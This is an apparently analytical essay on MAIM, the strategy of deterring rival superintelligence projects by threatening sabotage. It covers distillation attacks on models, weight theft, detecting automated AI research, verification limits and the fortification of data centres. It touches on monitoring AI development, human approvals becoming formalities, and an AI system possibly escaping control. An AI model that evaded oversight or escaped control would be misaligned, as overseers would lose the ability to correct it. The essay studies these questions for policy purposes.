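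In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using distillation to benefit from American research and that Chinese companies were using intermediaries to get around its access restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a legitimate customer might also reach.

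The American government then made the same accusation. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named those three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The agencies also described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

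China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accusers are commercial competitors and a rival government, and critics have accused the American developers themselves of training on other people's work without permission. But a company can see how the accounts on its own service are used, so the evidence that large-scale extraction took place is stronger than the evidence of how much it contributed to the Chinese models.

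Distillation plays a different role in MAIM from weight theft. It produces an imitation of the stronger model, and the distiller needs a good model of its own, enough chips to train it, and the stronger model's answers. A developer that sells access to its model has to provide those answers, but one that keeps a model for its own research does not. Distillation may therefore help a follower stay close until an intelligence recursion begins, then stop working just when the gap could grow fastest.

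### Whether a state could rely on theft

To keep a rival from gaining a lasting lead, a state relying on theft would need to steal the latest weights every month or two, and probably the rival's methods as well. If each theft had an 80% chance of success and the thefts were independent, the chance of six successes in a row would be about 26%. In practice they would not be independent, because a spy who kept good access might succeed every time, while a single discovery could close the route permanently. The state could not know beforehand that its access would last, and its rival would have increasingly capable AI to search for intruders.

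It would also be hard to threaten theft openly, because the target could move its weights to isolated servers or tighten its limits on outgoing data. It could not move a data centre's power supply so easily. After the accusations of distillation, for example, the leading American developers pledged to work together against it, Tom's Hardware reports, although people could still buy records of other users' conversations with the models. The thief might also face threats of its own, since the experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues made a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI assets their top priority.

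A government could steal a rival's model weights and then reveal the theft. A sample of the weights would be enough to prove it, because the owner could compare the sample with its own files. The thief would probably lose its access to the owner's systems but would keep the copy. The owner would then know that it had no monopoly on that model, but could still hope for one on the next, especially after repairing its security. The thief could put more pressure on the owner by threatening to publish the weights, which would make the model available to every other state and to criminals.

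A threat to steal a rival's methods would be harder to defeat than a threat to steal its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an important idea can leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party, and that good protection means dividing up knowledge so that few employees know all of it. At the higher security levels, it also means restricting researchers' travel and communication. These precautions would make spying harder but would also slow the developer's own research. Delaney lists forgoing SL5 security as an option for those who favour MAIM, partly because it would let rivals see more of a project. A developer might also stop short of SL5 to work faster, which would leave its methods within reach of a state that had openly threatened to steal them.

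## Detecting a dangerous project in time to stop it

To stop an intelligence recursion, a state has to notice it, decide to attack, prepare the operation and wait for the damage to take effect, all before the rival gains a decisive advantage.

### The time left for an attack

Suppose the recursion lasts six months. A foreign intelligence service notices it after two months, and its government debates the response for another month. Three months remain for the operation. That might be enough for hackers who already know the target, but not for an operation like Stuxnet, which took years to develop. The table compares this case with longer and shorter recursions.

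| Length of the recursion | Time to notice | Time to decide | Time left to prepare the attack and let it take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 1 month | 9 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 6 weeks | 2 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 1 week |

If the recursion lasted only six weeks, a government that needed two months to notice would find out after it had ended. A much faster government might have a week left to act, but that would be of little use unless its hackers were already inside the rival's systems.

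Early detection is also hard because little has happened yet. If the pace of research doubled every month for six months, the first two months would produce only about 5% of the total progress, and the first three about 11%. The government would have to risk a conflict over a project that had barely begun to pull ahead. But the last month would produce about half of the progress, so an attack that took effect after five months could still prevent much of it, unless the rival's improving AI had locked the attackers out by then.

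### How long a recursion would take

Hendrycks and Khoja write that in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. They attribute to David Abecassis the view that it could take days to weeks, but his essay for MIRI doesn't contain that figure. He says only that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify and respond to.

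How fast a recursion could move depends partly on whether AI researchers would have to keep training new models from scratch. If it needed four successive models, each training for six weeks, it would take about five and a half months even if the research in between took no time. It could move much faster if most of the gains came from better software around a model, or from further training of an existing one. Nobody has observed a recursion, so the projections rest on assumptions about such bottlenecks.

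If the recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, Hendrycks and Khoja think inspections and other transparency measures could help states commit to earlier red lines with wider safety margins. A line that a project crosses six months earlier gives its rivals six more months to respond, but more harmless projects would cross it too.

### Automation by degrees

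The timeline above assumes that a recursion has a starting date, but measurements from 2026 suggest that developers are automating AI research gradually. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make the ratings.

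The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

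METR's estimates are uncertain. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but thought the true pace could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found earlier signs of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, see good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress in AI capabilities.

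Anthropic's own figures also show that its research was far from fully automated. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's AI agents together worked more hours than its employees for the first time in March 2026, but they spent about 80% of their session time waiting for instructions, decisions or approval from people.

If AI speeds up research substantially before full automation, a developer could gain a large lead without crossing a red line set at full automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised the possibility of such an acceleration. If one side works at 1.9 times its rival's pace, its lead grows each year by almost 11 months of the rival's progress. At the low end of METR's range, the lead grows by about four months a year, and at the high end by two years. A rival that also used AI to speed up its research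 would fall behind more slowly, but a state that fears falling behind could have reason to attack while people still directed the other side's research.

The second weakness is that a developer could keep a few people approving the agents' decisions and deny that its research was fully autonomous. To tell whether the approvals were a real check or a formality, an outsider would have to know how often these people rejected the agents' proposals and whether they understood what they were approving.

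Even people with access to a company's data can disagree about whether AI has crossed much milder thresholds. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the company said in August its models had not reached it. After reviewing the evidence, METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models might plausibly have crossed it.

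In November, Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research. A foreign government would have to decide which kind of evidence justified an attack, probably with less information than Anthropic had.

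### Small steps

Strategists call approaching a red line in small steps "salami slicing", and Abecassis notes that the problem is familiar from the conflicts over Ukraine and Taiwan. In an AI race, a developer may do this without intending to test its rival, because it has commercial reasons to automate a little more of its research each month.

Suppose each month's advance adds two units of danger for the rival, and launching an attack would do the rival ten units of harm. Six advances together would then justify an attack, though no single one would. A government that looked at the total would see this, but it could nearly always wait another month for better evidence. It would also find it harder to explain why automating 30% of the research was intolerable after it had tolerated 26%.

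Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise red line announced in advance. An ambiguous line can even help deter small steps, because the rival cannot stop just short of a line it cannot locate. Suppose the rival is sure that an attack will come somewhere between 50% and 100% automation, with every level equally likely. Moving from 50% to 55% then carries a 10% risk of attack. If the rival reaches 75% without being attacked, the next five percentage points carry a 20% risk, and the risk keeps growing with each further step.

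The result changes if the rival suspects a bluff. If it initially sees a 50% chance that there is no line, the first step carries a risk of only 5%. Each step that goes unanswered is further evidence of a bluff, so a rival that reaches 95% without an attack should be about 91% sure that there is no line, and the last step carries a risk of only about 9%. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that the threatening state respond with limited attacks along the way, which would keep the rival from drawing this conclusion if the state were willing to launch them.

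One analogy they use to support their view of ambiguous lines comes from cyberattacks. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But this may be because no capable state has yet had enough reason to try. Meanwhile, Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group described earlier, spent years inside American infrastructure networks, so even if the threat deterred an attack, it did not prevent preparations for one.

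A major blackout is also obvious to everyone, so the ambiguity is only about how severe an attack has to be to cross the threshold. An invasion of Taiwan would be just as easy to see. But a rival might automate its research without any visible event, so a government could be unsure about both its own threshold and what the rival has done.

The other analogy is with laws, which often require "reasonable" behaviour without defining it and are still obeyed. Hendrycks and Khoja consider tax law, which avoids such terms, particularly fragile. Vague standards can guide people who want to stay out of trouble, but in law they depend on institutions that the two rivals lack. Courts interpret them through decades of cases, hear both sides and usually rule after the event. In a dispute over AI, the threatening state would judge its own case, with no precedents, and might have to act before the harm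 occurred.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a red line can be too vague, and give "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as an example. They expect continuing talks to make an ambiguous line clearer.

### What outsiders can see

A state also has to find out how far its rival has come. In their MAIM proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a well-defined technical problem, but they class surveilling rival projects and setting thresholds as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

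In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on three things that outsiders can observe: computing power, chips and data centres. Satellites can find large buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and trade records can help analysts estimate how many chips a country has. But analysts can learn little from either about what the chips are doing. The same data centre could be used to answer customers' questions one month and to run thousands of AI agents doing research the next.

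Arnold thinks new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and these leave no visible sign. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. R1 had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, which the company credited partly to better algorithms. If better methods halve the computing power needed every eight months, the rate reported earlier for 2012 to 2023, a data centre can do work that would have needed four times as many chips 16 months before, and satellite images would show no change.

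A developer's public products can mislead outsiders too. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's released models alone could still be read as showing steady progress, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only with its unreleased models' scores. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that outsiders find it difficult to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside the leading companies.

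Spies could fill some of the gap. Part of METR's evidence came from informal polls on Slack, which Hendrycks had named as a likely way into American AI companies. Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said in polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A spy who read this might report that a recursion was close, although benchmark scores had risen only about twice as fast as before. Even access to the company's secrets might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had removed from the public report was open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

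Arnold adds that espionage probably favours China. American companies have had weak security, while Chinese developers have close ties to a government with few limits on domestic surveillance. American intelligence can study the models that Chinese companies publish openly more easily than the ones they keep private. Either side could also spread false information to make its project look less advanced than it is. Spies sent to monitor a project could also steal its methods, so a state that caught them might not believe they had come only to watch.

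Arnold also expects development to spread over many laboratories and sites, which would stretch intelligence services further. This matters less for a recursion that needs hundreds of thousands of chips at once, because only a few sites could house it and a state could concentrate its spying on them. Detection would become harder if better methods let smaller sites do the same work.

### False alarms and missed warnings

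Poor information can lead a state to attack a harmless project or to overlook a dangerous one. Arnold imagines the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips for a bid for superintelligence, when the chips are for a national cloud computing service. He also imagines American spies missing a new model architecture that lets China reach superintelligence first.

Even fairly good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if recursions are rare. Suppose a government examines 100 suspicious projects, of which ten are recursions. It flags nine of the ten, but also wrongly flags 18 of the other 90, or 20%. Only nine of its 27 alarms, or one in three, are correct.

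The government might still attack on such evidence. If it considers a missed recursion ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, and expects an attack to work, it does better on average by attacking whenever the probability of a recursion exceeds about 9%. Two out of three attacks would then hit harmless projects. The rival would see that restraint had not kept its data centres safe, and would have less reason to respect the red line.

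Each side's fear can also increase the other's. Arnold describes a government that considers attacking first because it expects an attack from a rival that believes the government is close to superintelligence. Waiting for better information would reduce the risk of a mistake, but in a fast recursion the government might think it too dangerous to wait.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. States would fear one another's projects even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and MAIM at least offers inspections and a graduated set of limited responses. This fairly answers the charge that recommending MAIM creates the danger. It does not support the prediction that threats will stop a project, because a state cannot reliably punish a recursion it cannot recognise, whatever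 the cause.

The recommendation could also make matters worse if states adopted only part of it. A government that prepared attacks and came to regard them as legitimate, but had not secured inspections, would be more able to act on a false alarm and no better at recognising one. Inspections require the rival's agreement and preparing an attack does not, so the attacks would probably be ready first.

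### Using threats to win inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would improve visibility into rivals' AI projects. MIRI considers this circular because a state must be able to monitor the red line before it can threaten sabotage for crossing it, but would gain that ability only after the threat had worked.

Abecassis sees one solution to the detection problem. A state could threaten something other than the suspected project, such as ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival admits inspectors. He says this appears to be unprecedented and that states have reason to resist blackmail. The threatening state would also have to check the inspectors' findings carefully, since an unwilling host might show them only what it wanted them to see.

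A state could also avoid this circle by threatening to attack if its rival refuses inspection. It would not need inspectors to know that the rival had turned them away from a large data centre that satellites can see. But carrying out the threat would mean attacking a site that might be harmless, whose owner might only be protecting military or commercial secrets, so the rival would have good reason to doubt that the state would do it.

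Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect the arrangement to develop gradually. States would begin with espionage and rough red lines, then accept verification because they would rather see each other's projects than race without restrictions. The circle is less of an obstacle on this account, because imperfect espionage can support an imperfect threat from the start. The early period would still be the most dangerous, because states would have the poorest information and the vaguest red lines.

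### What verification could prove

Verification means checking whether a state is keeping to an agreement. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, distinguishes two kinds of nuclear verification that writers on AI often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country has not diverted material from its civilian nuclear programme to weapons, whereas arms-control inspectors check that rival states are observing agreed limits. MAIM needs the second kind between governments, but inspectors would also have to do something like the first inside each country's AI companies.

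Nuclear inspectors often had a physical signal to measure. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, and inspectors told the two apart by their neutron emissions (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, 2026). A model's weights offer no comparable outward sign of how it will behave. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) goes further and calls it a category error to apply the logic of counting and capping weapons to a general-purpose technology.

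Counting can still work for physical inputs, especially chips. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) examines a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors observe it. He thinks it makes sense to monitor large runs because they need many chips and a lot of power, and they produce evidence before the model is finished.

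Daley warns that the information needed to check such an agreement is hard to separate from valuable secrets. To learn whether a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might ask how the chips were connected, how busy they were and what they were computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks were. This would be especially awkward under MAIM, because an inspector who learned how a data centre worked would also learn how to sabotage it.

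Better AI could help monitors detect a forbidden run, but it could also help them infer secrets from records that had seemed harmless when the owner handed them over. Fear of this would make governments disclose less, which would leave more doubt and lead the other side to demand more access. Daley proposes systems that reveal only whether the inspected side is complying and let that side check what has been disclosed. He says no one has yet proven that such systems could work against a state adversary.

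How much doubt a government should accept is a political choice that no technical measure can settle. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell a test from an earthquake, but their science did not determine either number. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests. A government deciding how often to inspect a rival's data centres would face a similar choice, and opponents of an agreement could cite any imaginable way of cheating as a reason to reject it.

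A limit on training runs would cover only part of what MAIM is meant to prevent. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing power on each answer. Better methods can also allow a run below the limit to produce a model that would once have required a run above it. A state using existing models to run thousands of automated researchers might therefore extend its lead for months without breaking the agreement.

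Inspectors could look at how a company divides its chips between research and other work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log and disclose this split. They think the basic logs are too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. A company with 500,000 chips could then hide research on 30,000 of them, nearly twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. That might be too few to gain a decisive lead through recursive self-improvement while the other 94% did other work, though better methods would make the hidden chips more useful over time.

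These tools were not ready in late 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training at that point would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Daley's example of the nuclear test-ban treaty suggests how slow the preparation can be. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the treaty's verification system.

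For a state trying to stop a recursion, how quickly evidence arrives matters as much as how accurate it is. If monitoring cut the time to notice a six-month recursion from two months to two weeks, the threatening state would have four and a half months for its operation instead of three. The state might also decide faster, because its officials would have less to argue about. But Daley points out that a system that detects a forbidden run only after the rival has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

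His proposal also assumes that both sides care more about avoiding surprises than winning. He thinks this is plausible if neither expects a small lead to last. If a large enough lead could become permanent, the country behind would welcome monitoring, but the leader would have little reason to accept it. MAIM is based on the fear that such a lead is possible. The states that most need verification to make their threats work may therefore be the least able to get it by agreement.

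## Fortified AI projects compared with nuclear second-strike forces

A state that detects an intelligence recursion in time still has to be able to stop it. Its rival can make that harder by burying data centres, spreading its chips over many sites and improving its security. Nuclear powers have protected their weapons in similar ways since the 1950s, which made nuclear deterrence more reliable. Under MAIM, such protection weakens deterrence because it helps the state that others are trying to deter.

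### How a nuclear force survives an attack

In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued that to deter a nuclear attack, a country must be able to strike back after suffering one. Many strategists in the 1950s had assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would deter each other automatically. Wohlstetter argued that even a large arsenal might not be enough, since one outdated bomb could destroy many modern aircraft and missiles. The surviving weapons would also need an order to launch, enough range to reach their targets, and a way past the enemy's defences.

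Suppose a country has 50 nuclear weapons, and a surprise attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. On average, five survive. An attacker could expect to destroy 90% of the force and still be almost certain to face retaliation. If each surviving weapon had only a 50% chance of reaching its target, the chance that none got through would rise to about 8%.

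The result depends on the weapons being separate targets. If all 50 are kept at five bases, and one bomb has a 90% chance of destroying everything at a base, the attacker has about a 59% chance of destroying them all, because it needs only five successes instead of 50. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* similarly warns that unprotected missiles at fixed overseas bases would probably not survive a well-coordinated attack.

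Submarines protect missiles by being hard to find, though losing one would be serious because each carries many missiles. Nuclear powers also put missiles in concrete silos and on mobile launchers. These methods have different weaknesses, so a breakthrough in tracking submarines would not make the silos easier to destroy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the national security researcher Nikita Lalwani says that a force is survivable if a substantial part of it could withstand any potential attack and last throughout a crisis.

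A protected force also gives governments time to think. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* argued that a vulnerable American bomber force would make both the United States and the Soviet Union "trigger happy", because each would fear losing the chance to strike first. If the bombers could survive an attack, the United States could devastate the Soviet Union whether it struck first or second, and neither side would gain by hurrying.

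### Ten data centres instead of one

Dispersal can protect an AI project in the same way. If an attacker has a 90% chance of disabling any one site, it has a 90% chance of stopping a project that has only one. If the project can continue at any of ten sites, the attacker has to disable all ten, and the chance of that is about 35% if each attack succeeds or fails independently.

In the model of deterrence set out earlier, this lowers the chance of successful sabotage from about 73% to 28%, with detection and will still at 0.9 each. Suppose that finishing the project would cost a tenth of the prize's value, and that the state does not fear another state finishing first. To deter it, the threatener would have to add a punishment worth about 2.2 times the prize, compared with about 0.23 times the prize if the project had only one site.

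But data centres often run the same software, so one flaw might let an attacker into all of them. The table shows the effect of some chance that the attacker knows of such a flaw. Each site's overall chance of being disabled stays at 90%, so the only change is in how likely the sites are to fail together.

| Arrangement | Chance of disabling every site |
|---|---|
| One site | 90% |
| Ten sites that fail independently | 35% |
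| Ten sites, with a 50% chance of a shared flaw | 55% |
| Ten sites, with an 80% chance of a shared flaw | 80% |

If there is an 80% chance that the sites share a flaw, ten sites are barely safer than one. A developer could reduce the danger by using different software and equipment at different sites, much as a nuclear power uses both submarines and silos. That would be expensive and would make the sites harder to run as one system.

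The 35% figure also makes dispersal look more effective than it is, because a developer needs more than one surviving site. If the ten sites are the same size, the independent attacks leave a 35% chance that none is working, a 39% chance that one is, and a 19% chance that two are. The developer therefore has about a 93% chance of losing at least 80% of its chips. Five surviving nuclear weapons could still destroy five cities, but one surviving data centre would have only a tenth of the project's computing power, so a six-week training run would take more than a year.

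A saboteur may not have a 90% chance of disabling each site, though. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If the chance were 50% per site, the chance of disabling all ten would be about 0.1%, and half the chips would survive on average. Dispersal would then leave the developer with a slower project instead of a nearly useless one.

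### The treaty against missile defence

A secure nuclear force lets a state retaliate after being attacked, so a potential attacker has to expect punishment. Securing an AI project instead protects the state that would cross the red line, which then has less to fear from crossing it. Mazarr makes the related objection that MAIM "inverts" the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on both sides remaining able to disable each other's projects.

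Deterrence under MAIM depends most on the survival of the threatening state's ability to sabotage. Some sabotage tools are much more fragile than a nuclear-armed submarine. A software update can remove access to a rival's network that took years to gain, though it would not affect missiles able to hit a data centre. Security measures that look purely defensive can therefore disarm a rival that relies on hacking.

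Missile defence raised a similar problem during the Cold War, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an analogy. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles. They feared that such defences could make a first strike more attractive. In the example above, a defence able to stop 20 weapons would let 30 through if the enemy launched all 50. But if a surprise attack had already destroyed all but five, the defence could stop all five. A country that built such a defence might therefore appear to be preparing a first strike.

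Cost was another argument against missile defence. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent describes a study he directed for the American government on limiting the damage from a nuclear war. It concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such defence with a larger attack that cost less than the defence. Both countries could therefore spend heavily on defences and additional weapons and be no safer.

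The cost comparison is less clear for AI. A developer can store another copy of its weights cheaply, and a saboteur would have to spend far more to find and destroy it. But a new data centre costs billions of dollars, and an attacker might disable it with weapons costing a tiny fraction of that. The ABM argument is therefore more convincing for data centres than for models.

The ABM Treaty was also easier to monitor than a promise to leave AI projects vulnerable, because missile defences needed large radars and launch sites that satellites could see. Outsiders cannot easily see how well a company protects its software, and every developer needs some protection against ordinary criminals. The treaty left both countries open to a nuclear attack that neither expected to suffer as long as deterrence worked, while MAIM leaves projects open to limited sabotage that a rival might use as a warning.

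### Whether developers can fortify a project

Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, according to *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready* (Balents, 2026). The obvious protection against such attacks is to build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building on the surface. If an ordinary data centre took two years, a buried one would take six to ten. A rival could use those extra years to build and run ordinary data centres with newer chips.

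Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to go underground easily. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to get rid of about one gigawatt of heat. If the site were buried, its cooling equipment and power lines would have to reach the surface, where a missile could hit them. Burial would still protect the chips, and if pumps and cables were easier to replace than chips, an attack might interrupt the project for weeks instead of months.

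Physical fortifications do not protect an AI project from its own employees. If 500 employees can reach important systems and a foreign intelligence service has a 0.1% chance of recruiting each one, it has about a 39% chance of recruiting at least one. A single employee might not be able to do much damage, especially if sensitive actions need approval from several people, but such rules would also slow everyone else's work.

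The supply chain also remains exposed. A buried data centre still needs chips, spare parts and software from outside, which a rival could block or tamper with before they arrive. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller observes that an AI industry has so many targets that protecting some may achieve little, because the attacker can choose those that are still weak. The defender also has to pay for protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks.

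A rival could also attack while the fortified site is under construction, and it would have reason to hurry because the site would be much harder to destroy once finished. In the 1950s, RAND worried about the same pressure to strike early. An early enough attack might destroy few chips and kill few people, but the rival would be bombing a building site before the owner had done anything dangerous there, and the owner might only have wanted protection from drones.

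These obstacles make complete protection unlikely within a few years, but a project may not need it. If the developer keeps offline copies of its weights and checkpoints, even destroying every working data centre would only delay the project. Mueller also mentions a cheap but ruthless way to discourage an attack, which is to put valuable sites near civilians so that a strike would be more likely to start a wider war. The MAIM proposal suggests the opposite, building data centres away from cities.

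Training at several sites has also become more practical. Each site can train its own copy of the model on different data, with the sites regularly combining their results to keep the copies the same. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained its Gemini 2.5 models on chips in several data centres. Later that year, Microsoft announced that it had linked new sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so that they could train models together.

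The connection between sites can slow training. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and the sites exchange two bytes for each one, or two terabytes in total. Sending that takes 16 seconds at one terabit per second. If each training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results after every step, the run takes 2.6 times as long, unless the system can calculate and send data at the same time. If they exchange results once every 500 steps, the run takes only about 0.3% longer. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind found that training eight separate copies this way worked about as well as the usual method, but their models were small, and larger ones may need more frequent exchanges.

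Spreading a training run over several sites can make sabotage easier. If the run needs every site, the attacker has to disable only one. With ten sites and an independent 20% chance of disabling each, the attacker has about an 89% chance of stopping the run. Engineers can avoid this by letting the remaining sites continue alone, but the run will then have fewer chips. Outsiders who know only that a developer trains at several sites therefore can't infer much about how well its project would survive an attack.

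Better cybersecurity might help more quickly than building underground. Cutting a system off from outside networks, as RAND's SL5 requires for most uses of the weights, makes the system harder to sabotage and its weights harder to steal, though it would not stop a missile. Even without reaching SL5, a developer could make hacking much harder. Hendrycks and Khoja's claim about the cost of defending against every kind of attack is plausible, but a developer could still choose to block the quiet, limited attacks that the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder depend on.

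### Seven contrasts with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. They think four are missing under MAIM and three are uncertain. The table gives their view of each feature and adds whether it matters if a state acts before its rival finishes a project instead of retaliating afterwards.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | The situation under MAIM | Whether preventive sabotage needs it |
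|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | Missing, because AI advances in small steps | Yes, at least a rough one |
| An attack that the victim can see coming | Missing, because a state could hide its project or its abilities | Yes, the saboteur has to see the project |
| Clear evidence of who attacked | Missing, because AI could imitate another country's methods | Not to stop the project |
| Weapons for retaliation that survive an attack | Uncertain, because nobody knows what future AI attacks could do | No, but the ability to sabotage has to last |
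| Retaliation that is very likely to work | Uncertain, because owners can rebuild or move a project | Yes, the sabotage has to work |
| Little risk of losing control of the weapons | Uncertain, because an AI system might escape control | No, since this risk is a reason for sabotage |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | Missing so far | Yes, if the aim is to deter |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison uses the wrong standard. They argue that MAIM is preemption against an imminent threat, so it needs neither retaliation nor proof of who attacked. They compare it with American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and point out that nuclear deterrence has lasted even though its assumptions have often fit reality poorly.

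The reply is right about retaliation, because a state that disables its rival's chips has stopped the work whether or not it could survive a later attack. With AI, unlike with nuclear weapons, the risk of losing control gives other states more reason to sabotage a project and might give the owner a reason to stop.

It is also partly right about attribution. Suppose three states could each sabotage a project, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, so the owner can see that the project is a bad bet without knowing which state would succeed. But to negotiate, the owner has to know which state is attacking and what would make it stop. An anonymous saboteur can't credibly promise to leave the owner alone. The owner might also blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

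Even if MAIM is called preemption, it still requires a recognisable threat and a reliable attack, and both are arguably more important than they are for nuclear retaliation. A government with a secure nuclear force can wait until it knows it is under attack, because its weapons will survive, but one that relies on preventing a recursion loses its chance if it waits too long, so it has to act on poorer evidence. Nuclear retaliation that might fail can still deter, because even partial success would be catastrophic for the other side, whereas failed sabotage may leave the rival's project almost unharmed.

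The comparison with Iran also leaves out that the United States and China, unlike Iran, could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, Khoja accepts that several features make nuclear deterrence much more stable than MAIM, but he thinks the article overstates MAIM's difficulties. He argues that a capable state can still severely disrupt any project that needs a vast concentration of computing power.

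### Staying vulnerable on purpose

Khoja is less sure that this will last. He says that states should work to keep AI projects vulnerable even if new methods need less computing power or allow developers to spread it out. For example, states might agree to keep their chips in a few large centres after the technology no longer required it. This would help with detection, since satellites can see a large data centre more easily than a hundred small ones. But it would give up the protection that dispersal offers against accidents, criminals and countries outside the agreement.

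Another reason to leave some digital weaknesses is that they give rivals an alternative to missiles. Hendrycks wanted states to prepare cyberattacks partly because they would make physical strikes unnecessary. If a developer's cyber defences became too strong for any hacker, a rival that feared its project would have to either accept the danger or launch a physical attack.

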